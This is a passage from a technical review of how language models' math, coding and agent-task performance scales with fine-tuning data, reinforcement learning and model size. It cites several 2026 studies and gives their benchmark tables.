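On those problems, ordinary RL stops working. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why. If every attempt at a problem is wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *CoScale-RL* gives the chance of avoiding this. For a model that succeeds with probability *p*, a group of *N* attempts contains both right and wrong answers with probability

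$$1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$$

| Success rate | 16 attempts | 512 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 100% |
| 1% | 15% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 40% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% |

A model therefore gets almost no practice on the problems it most needs to learn. One remedy is to fine-tune it on a few worked solutions, so that its success rate rises just above zero, and then train it with RL. The CoScale-RL team tried this on an AIME 2025 problem that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had failed 4,096 times. After SFT on 50 solutions by a larger model, the Qwen model solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts. Fifty steps of RL, with 512 attempts per step, then raised its accuracy on the problem to 80 percent.

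The model sometimes solved eight variants with different numbers before training on them, so it hadn't just memorized the answer. After 80 more steps of RL, its accuracy on them also rose above 80 percent. This is strong evidence that the problem wasn't too hard for a model of that size, though a developer couldn't give every hard problem this much attention.

The team's main experiment used a model a third as large, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and only problems in combinatorics and probability. The team added up to eight worked solutions for each problem that the model solved less than 5 percent of the time. Once the model solved a problem more often than that, the team moved the problem to RL, and allowed more attempts per problem if progress stalled.

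| Training | 200 new problems | MATH500 subset | General puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 2.6 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| SFT, several solutions per problem | 4.3 | 23.2 | 5.4 |
| SFT, one solution per problem, then ordinary RL | 5.6 | 16.7 | 8.4 |
| CoScale-RL | 14.2 | 40.7 | 6.8 |

The extra solutions helped little until RL followed them. Scores on general puzzles hardly moved, and the model still solved only 1.3 percent of a set of olympiad problems, so the method didn't make a tiny model strong in general. But the results are evidence that the failure of ordinary RL on hard problems, which Yadav's team called a "capacity boundary", is not a fixed limit for models this small.

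Cai and colleagues used a similar approach on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 training problems that the model solved rarely or not at all in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then ran RL. Average pass@256 on AIME and MATH500 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. Guessing inflates pass@256 on AIME, but it would do so for both methods.

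### Learning past an RL plateau without a teacher

The best model has no stronger teacher to copy. In *Steer, Don't Tell*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2026) looked for a way around this that needs only a reference solution to each problem. They trained Qwen3-8B with RL until it stopped improving, then collected 197 problems it had failed to solve in 64 attempts each.

For each failed attempt, the same model read the reference solution and wrote a hint about what had gone wrong, without revealing the answer. It then resumed the attempt from a point where the hint would strongly change its next token. It could choose only tokens that it would have given more than a 2 percent chance without the hint. Up to four rounds of this produced correct solutions to 147 of the 197 problems. The team fine-tuned the model on these solutions and resumed RL.

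| Training after the plateau | SFT examples | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More RL | – | 70.0 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 61.9 |
| Solutions written with the reference in view, then RL | 788 | 67.1 | 74.6 | 44.3 | 62.0 |
| Solutions written with restricted hints, then RL | 588 | 74.2 | 71.7 | 54.5 | 66.8 |

When the model could see the reference solution, it produced correct answers to all 197 problems, but training on them added nothing on average. The restricted method covered fewer problems but gained almost 5 points. Wu's team argues that a correct solution is useful only if the student could plausibly have written it unaided. A solution written while looking at the answer tends to rely on steps that the student would have no reason to take. This could also explain some SFT plateaus, since a teacher's traces may be correct but contain steps that the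 student can't reproduce.

The gain is a little over twice its standard error, which counts only variation between attempts. The team also chose each method's best checkpoint by its test scores. A 4-billion-parameter model gained about as much (5.2 points), so the gain is less likely to be due to chance.

### Distillation against RL at a trillion parameters

Tang and colleagues compared imitation and practice at a much larger scale. They applied RL directly to two base models, with 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and also trained both on solutions by an RL-trained expert. The smaller model apparently learned from the larger one, and the larger model learned from an earlier version of itself.

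| Model | Training | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 billion | RL | 63.5 | 65.3 | 50.3 |
| 104 billion | SFT on the expert's solutions | 77.2 | 78.0 | 62.6 |
| 1 trillion | RL | 83.3 | 84.2 | 66.2 |
| 1 trillion | SFT on its own shortened solutions | 87.3 | 88.1 | 71.2 |
| 1 trillion | Further RL | 91.6 | 92.5 | 78.1 |

On AIME 2025, the smaller model scored almost 14 points higher after SFT than after RL, so its RL score wasn't the limit for its size either. SFT closed about two thirds of its gap to the trillion-parameter model's first RL score.

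Tang's team instead concludes that size limits how well a model can perform. The larger model learned faster and scored higher under RL, but the comparison involves only two models, and the larger one also has more knowledge from pretraining. The team considers distillation efficient but limited to what some model can already do, so the largest models have to rely on their own exploration. They also think RL can't supply mathematical ideas missing from pretraining, which may be the more serious limit.

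### What calculation tools change

A model that can run code doesn't need to do long calculations in text. If one unreliable calculation causes most of the failures on a problem, as with the tetrahedron question that Sun's team broke into parts, doing that calculation in code could prevent those failures with no further training.

Tools can also let a model search through cases instead of finding an insight. A short program could check all 256 colorings in the octagon question that R1 got wrong, or count the rectangles in a 12-sided figure. Tools are less useful when the number of cases is unlimited or the question requires a proof.

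*Vibe Reasoning* (2025) describes how GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro solved Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with human guidance. Running Python exposed errors and helped GPT-5 spot the pattern behind the answer, but the case study doesn't separate the effect of the code from that of the guidance. Scores with and without tools also belong on separate curves.

### Competition math in late 2026

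Models now score far above the 2025 plateaus. The mid-2026 figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4 are from Tang and colleagues. Those for Beam and GLM 5.2, two large open models, are from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). *Think Twice* (October 2026) tested the two small models at the top of the table.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
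| Qwen3.5 4B | 4.2 billion | 73.3 | 35.6 |
| Metis-1.6 Logos | 10.2 billion | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, after Wu's method | 8 billion | 71.7 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Max | – | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 95.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 98.3 | 96.7 |
| Beam | 501 billion | 97.7 | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 744 billion | 99.2 | – |

The leading models now get nearly full marks on AIME, but harder tests still leave room for improvement. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the eight large open models in the Beam report score between 3 and 23 percent.

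The small models in the table are more than 20 points behind on AIME and more than 30 behind on HMMT. Even smaller models have done better, so this gap doesn't mark the limit for models of their size. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that VibeThinker-1.5B, built on a Qwen2.5 math model, scored 74.4 on AIME 2025 and 50.4 on HMMT 2025. Both scores are higher than R1's and those of AceReason-Nemotron 1.1, which has almost five times as many parameters as VibeThinker.

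Its successor, described in *VibeThinker-3B* (2026), scored between 76 and 94 percent on five math benchmarks. On a test that depends on knowledge, it scored 70.2, clearly behind the strongest large models.

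## Do coding and agent tasks flatten in the same way?

When a model only has to write a program, the curves look much like those for math. X-Coder's contest scores were still rising at 200,000 tasks, and OpenThoughts' coding scores rose with its math scores, except for a dip at 100,000 examples. An agent, which is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, has to take many actions and respond to the result of each one.

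A training example for an agent is a record of a whole job. To fix a software bug, the teacher reads the report, searches the project's files, runs the code, edits it and runs the tests, often over dozens of turns. The records of office work that Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected in *Agent-R²* average 18 steps and 41,800 tokens, so 4,000 of them contain about as much text as 280,000 of SynthLLM's math examples.

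Software tasks are also expensive to make, because each one needs a working copy of the project in which the tests will run. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that building 45,320 of these environments for the OpenSWE dataset took 64 machines about two weeks.

### SWE-Master's plateau near 58 percent

In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) report a plateau in fixing software. They had two teacher models attempt each issue 3 to 12 times. They kept records of successful attempts, up to 80,000 tokens long, and discarded issues that the teachers always or never solved. They then trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B for five epochs and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, where unit tests decide whether a fix works.

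As the training data grew to 60,000 examples, the share of issues resolved rose from 6.2 to 57.8 percent. Song and colleagues describe the rise as logarithmic, with little gain past 48,000 examples, and suggest that imitation had reached its limit.

The flat stretch from 48,000 to 60,000 examples is too short to show that the gains have leveled off. It is about a third of a doubling, so a student model gaining five points per doubling would add only 1.6 points, which is less than the 2.2-point standard error of a single score on 500 issues.

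The 60,000 may also include repeats. Song and colleagues list 12,567 records in their final dataset, and five epochs over those come to about 63,000. If the curve follows one dataset through five passes, the flat part is roughly the last pass, when the learning rate had fallen close to a tenth of its peak. The flattening would then reflect repetition and the training schedule, and we couldn't use it to judge the effect of adding new data.

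A model of this size can score higher than 57.8 percent. Reinforcement learning raised the same model to 61.4. The OpenSWE team got 62.4 from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with SFT alone, although the score fell to 59.8 when a different program connected the model to its tools. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, went from 22.0 to 64.0.

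Smaller models have also kept improving at resolving software issues as training data grows. In *SWE-Dev* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 13.0 percent with 574 training records to 22.8 percent with 16,639, or two points per doubling of the data. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on records of an agent that edits code without running it. Its score rose from 42.1 to 49.1 percent between 4,000 and 150,000 examples, or 1.3 points per doubling. The gains were fastest before 32,000 examples.

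### Familiar tasks and unfamiliar ones

Pan and colleagues tested the same student models on two sets of office tasks. A model created the training tasks by extracting realistic workflows from web text, finding public files to go with them, and writing an assignment and a rubric (a list of grading criteria) for each. Claude Opus 4.5 then completed the assignments, and the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on the records of that work. They tested it on 100 held-out tasks made by the same process and on GDPval, a set of 220 professional assignments from OpenAI.

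| Training records | Held-out synthetic tasks (0 to 1) | GDPval (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.254 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.486 | 43.3 |
| 2,000 | 0.507 | 44.9 |
| 4,000 | 0.617 | 45.5 |

As the training data grew from 1,000 to 4,000 records, the student closed a quarter of its gap to a perfect score on the held-out tasks, but only 4 percent of its gap on GDPval.

The held-out tasks may make the progress look larger than it is. Pan and colleagues revised some rubrics after checking them against Claude's own solutions, so a student that imitates Claude more closely could score better for that reason alone. They also regard GDPval as similar to their training data rather than as an outside test. Even so, the gap is large.

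Claude Opus 4.5 scores 72.6 on GDPval, so the benchmark has plenty of room left. Model size doesn't explain the stall either, because the same 4-billion-parameter model reached 51.0 when the team used 1,000 of the tasks for reinforcement learning instead of SFT. Those tasks came from the same process as the rest, so narrow data can't fully explain the stall.

Part of the trouble was that the student completed fewer tasks after SFT on 3,000 records. Its completion rate on GDPval fell from 87 to 78 percent, even though it took 39 tool steps per task instead of 7. Reinforcement learning raised the completion rate to 91 percent. Similarly, students trained on long reasoning traces sometimes ran out of tokens before reaching an answer.

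Narrow data is a better explanation for a split in chemistry, where the model gives a single answer and uses no tools. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) started with questions and answers about molecules, covering 14 kinds of task. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the answers, had this specialist write reasoning traces, and kept the complete traces that ended in the correct answer. They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on 50,000 to 360,000 of them.

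Training on the full set raised the student's score on the 14 tasks from 19.3 to 32.5. The gain between 50,000 and 360,000 examples is probably much smaller than those 13.2 points, because a student trained on only a sample of the traces scored 29.5 in another experiment. Scores on general chemistry tests stayed flat throughout, and scores on math, coding and logic fell slightly.

Tu and colleagues also shifted this balance without changing the model's size. When they updated all of the specialist teacher's weights instead of selected layers, its student scored 40.6 on the molecule tasks but only 46.1 on general chemistry, where the untrained model scored about 60. Training a student on one kind of question can therefore make it worse at others, and how much worse depends on how developers train the teacher.

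Training a model on one narrow skill can also affect its other skills. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models to work from a long document instead of from memory. They took 3,515 public documents, changed names and numbers, and had a model write questions about the altered versions. They kept a question only if the teacher model did much better with the document than without it. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model as the student and tested it mainly on CL-bench, which has 1,899 tasks based on long documents.

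| Training examples | CL-bench |
|---|---|
| None | 13.7 |
| 100 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 20.2 |
| 9,625 | 22.8 |

The student gained 1.3 points per doubling up to 1,000 examples and 0.8 after that, so the curve had slowed but not flattened. It may not have much further to go with this teacher, which scores 23.9 itself. (A stronger teacher might not help, since the best-scoring of the three that the team tried produced the weakest student.)

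CL-bench is fairly similar to this student model's training data, because the team chose documents to match 16 of the benchmark's 18 categories. Training on the full dataset also raised scores on some less similar tests. The score for following precise instructions rose from 57.7 to 71.7 percent, and the score on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles rose from 47.4 to 63.8. Programming scores barely changed, and factual recall fell by two points. The team measured these scores only before training and after training on the full dataset, so we can't tell whether they leveled off earlier than the CL-bench score did.

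### Ten times the data or four times the parameters?

Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, which covers two model sizes and clearly separates the benchmarks used during development from those held out. They developed their data using SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89 tasks that an agent does by typing commands) and an easier set of similar command-line tasks. They ran the other five benchmarks only after the recipe was final. All the student models are Qwen3 models.

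| Benchmark | 8B, untrained | 8B, 10,000 records | 8B, 100,000 records | 32B, untrained | 32B, 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 13.2 | 22.7 | 38.9 | 29.1 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 2.2 | 7.9 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 11.7 | 14.2 | 15.9 | 28.9 | 32.4 |
| BFCL (calling software tools) | 34.4 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 85.9 |
| MedAgentBench (health care) | 3.8 | 25.8 | 36.2 | 6.8 | 47.8 |
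| GAIA (general assistance) | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.6 | 9.7 | 23.6 |
| FinanceAgent (financial research) | 1.3 | 14.7 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 44.0 |

Ten times the data raised the smaller model's average on the first two benchmarks from 15.3 to 24.9. On the other five, which were unfamiliar, its average rose only from 27.9 to 28.4. This fits the pattern in Agent-R², but the second average includes a drop of 13.5 points on BFCL and a rise of 10.4 on MedAgentBench. Without BFCL, the average on the unfamiliar benchmarks rose by four points.

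After training on 100,000 records, the larger model averaged 46.7 on the same five benchmarks. It led by 13 points before training and 18 after. On unfamiliar tasks, then, four times the parameters helped far more than ten times the data, though most of that advantage came from pretraining.

The amount of data a smaller model would need to match a larger one depends on the task. On SWE-bench Verified, the 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.9 points per doubling of its training data. At that rate, it would match the larger model's 54.0 with about 850,000 records, which a developer might plausibly collect. On Terminal-Bench, it gained 0.9 points per doubling and would need about 13 billion records to match the larger model. Both estimates are crude extrapolations from two data points.

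In other teams' results, larger datasets also tend to go with higher Terminal-Bench scores. The table combines Raoof and colleagues' scores with those from *Meta-Task* (2026; 3,221 records), *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026; 10,680 records) and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026; over 260,000 records). Every student is a Qwen3 model.

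| Training records | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3,221 | – | – | 31.8 |
| 10,680 | 13.5 | 19.9 | 29.6 |
| 100,000 | 10.9 | – | 26.2 |
| Over 260,000 | 13.0 | 20.2 | 27.4 |

The largest dataset has about 80 times as many records as the smallest, yet students of the same size score within a few points of each other. Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters at least doubles the score for every dataset with students of both sizes. Raoof's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model with SFT and then reinforcement learning, and it also reached 13.5. Compared with the math experiments above 7 billion parameters, these results more strongly support the claim that hard tasks need a larger model.

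This still doesn't prove a fixed limit. *Meta-Task* and *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* each report that scores rose with more of their own data at both model sizes tested. The students also share a model family, so a different 8-billion-parameter model might do better. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports 60.67 percent with only about 3,000 long records, but it used a later version of the benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

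Using a larger student model didn't help on every kind of task, either. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, the 32-billion-parameter student solved half of the model-training tasks, compared with 5 percent for the smallest student. But it solved none of the 13 tasks in math, scientific computing, games and video, and the smaller students solved almost none. The teacher scores only 38.2 overall, so it may fail at many of these tasks too.

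### Better data can shrink the gap between sizes

The OpenSWE experiment compares models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters on software issues. *daVinci-Env* reports that both models' scores rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training steps, without flattening, and that the larger model's lead widened. The evidence for a widening lead is weak, because it grew only from 3.1 to 3.6 points with one agent program and stayed at 5.2 with the other.

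The choice of dataset changed the lead much more:

| Training data | 32B | 72B | Lead of the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench, an earlier dataset | 50.2 | 63.4 | 13.2 |
| OpenSWE | 62.4 | 66.0 | 3.6 |
| Both | 61.4 | 68.0 | 6.6 |

Changing the dataset raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score by 12 points, almost as much as more than doubling its size would have. A team with only the earlier dataset could easily have concluded that the model was too small to get much past 50 percent. The larger model had less to gain from the better dataset, though it made better use of the two datasets together.

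Raoof's team found that even a modest change to the tasks could make scores rise again after they had levelled off. When the team grew its dataset from 31,600 to 100,000 records by collecting more attempts at the same tasks, scores stayed within the noise. The team then had a model rewrite 997 questions about a cryptocurrency platform into more than 21,000 versions, without adding any new underlying problems, and included every version in the training set at least once.

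With this data, the 32-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points on a 100-issue subset of SWE-bench Verified and 5.0 points on Terminal-Bench over the same range. In experiments with only 10,000 records, rewriting the tasks did not reliably help.
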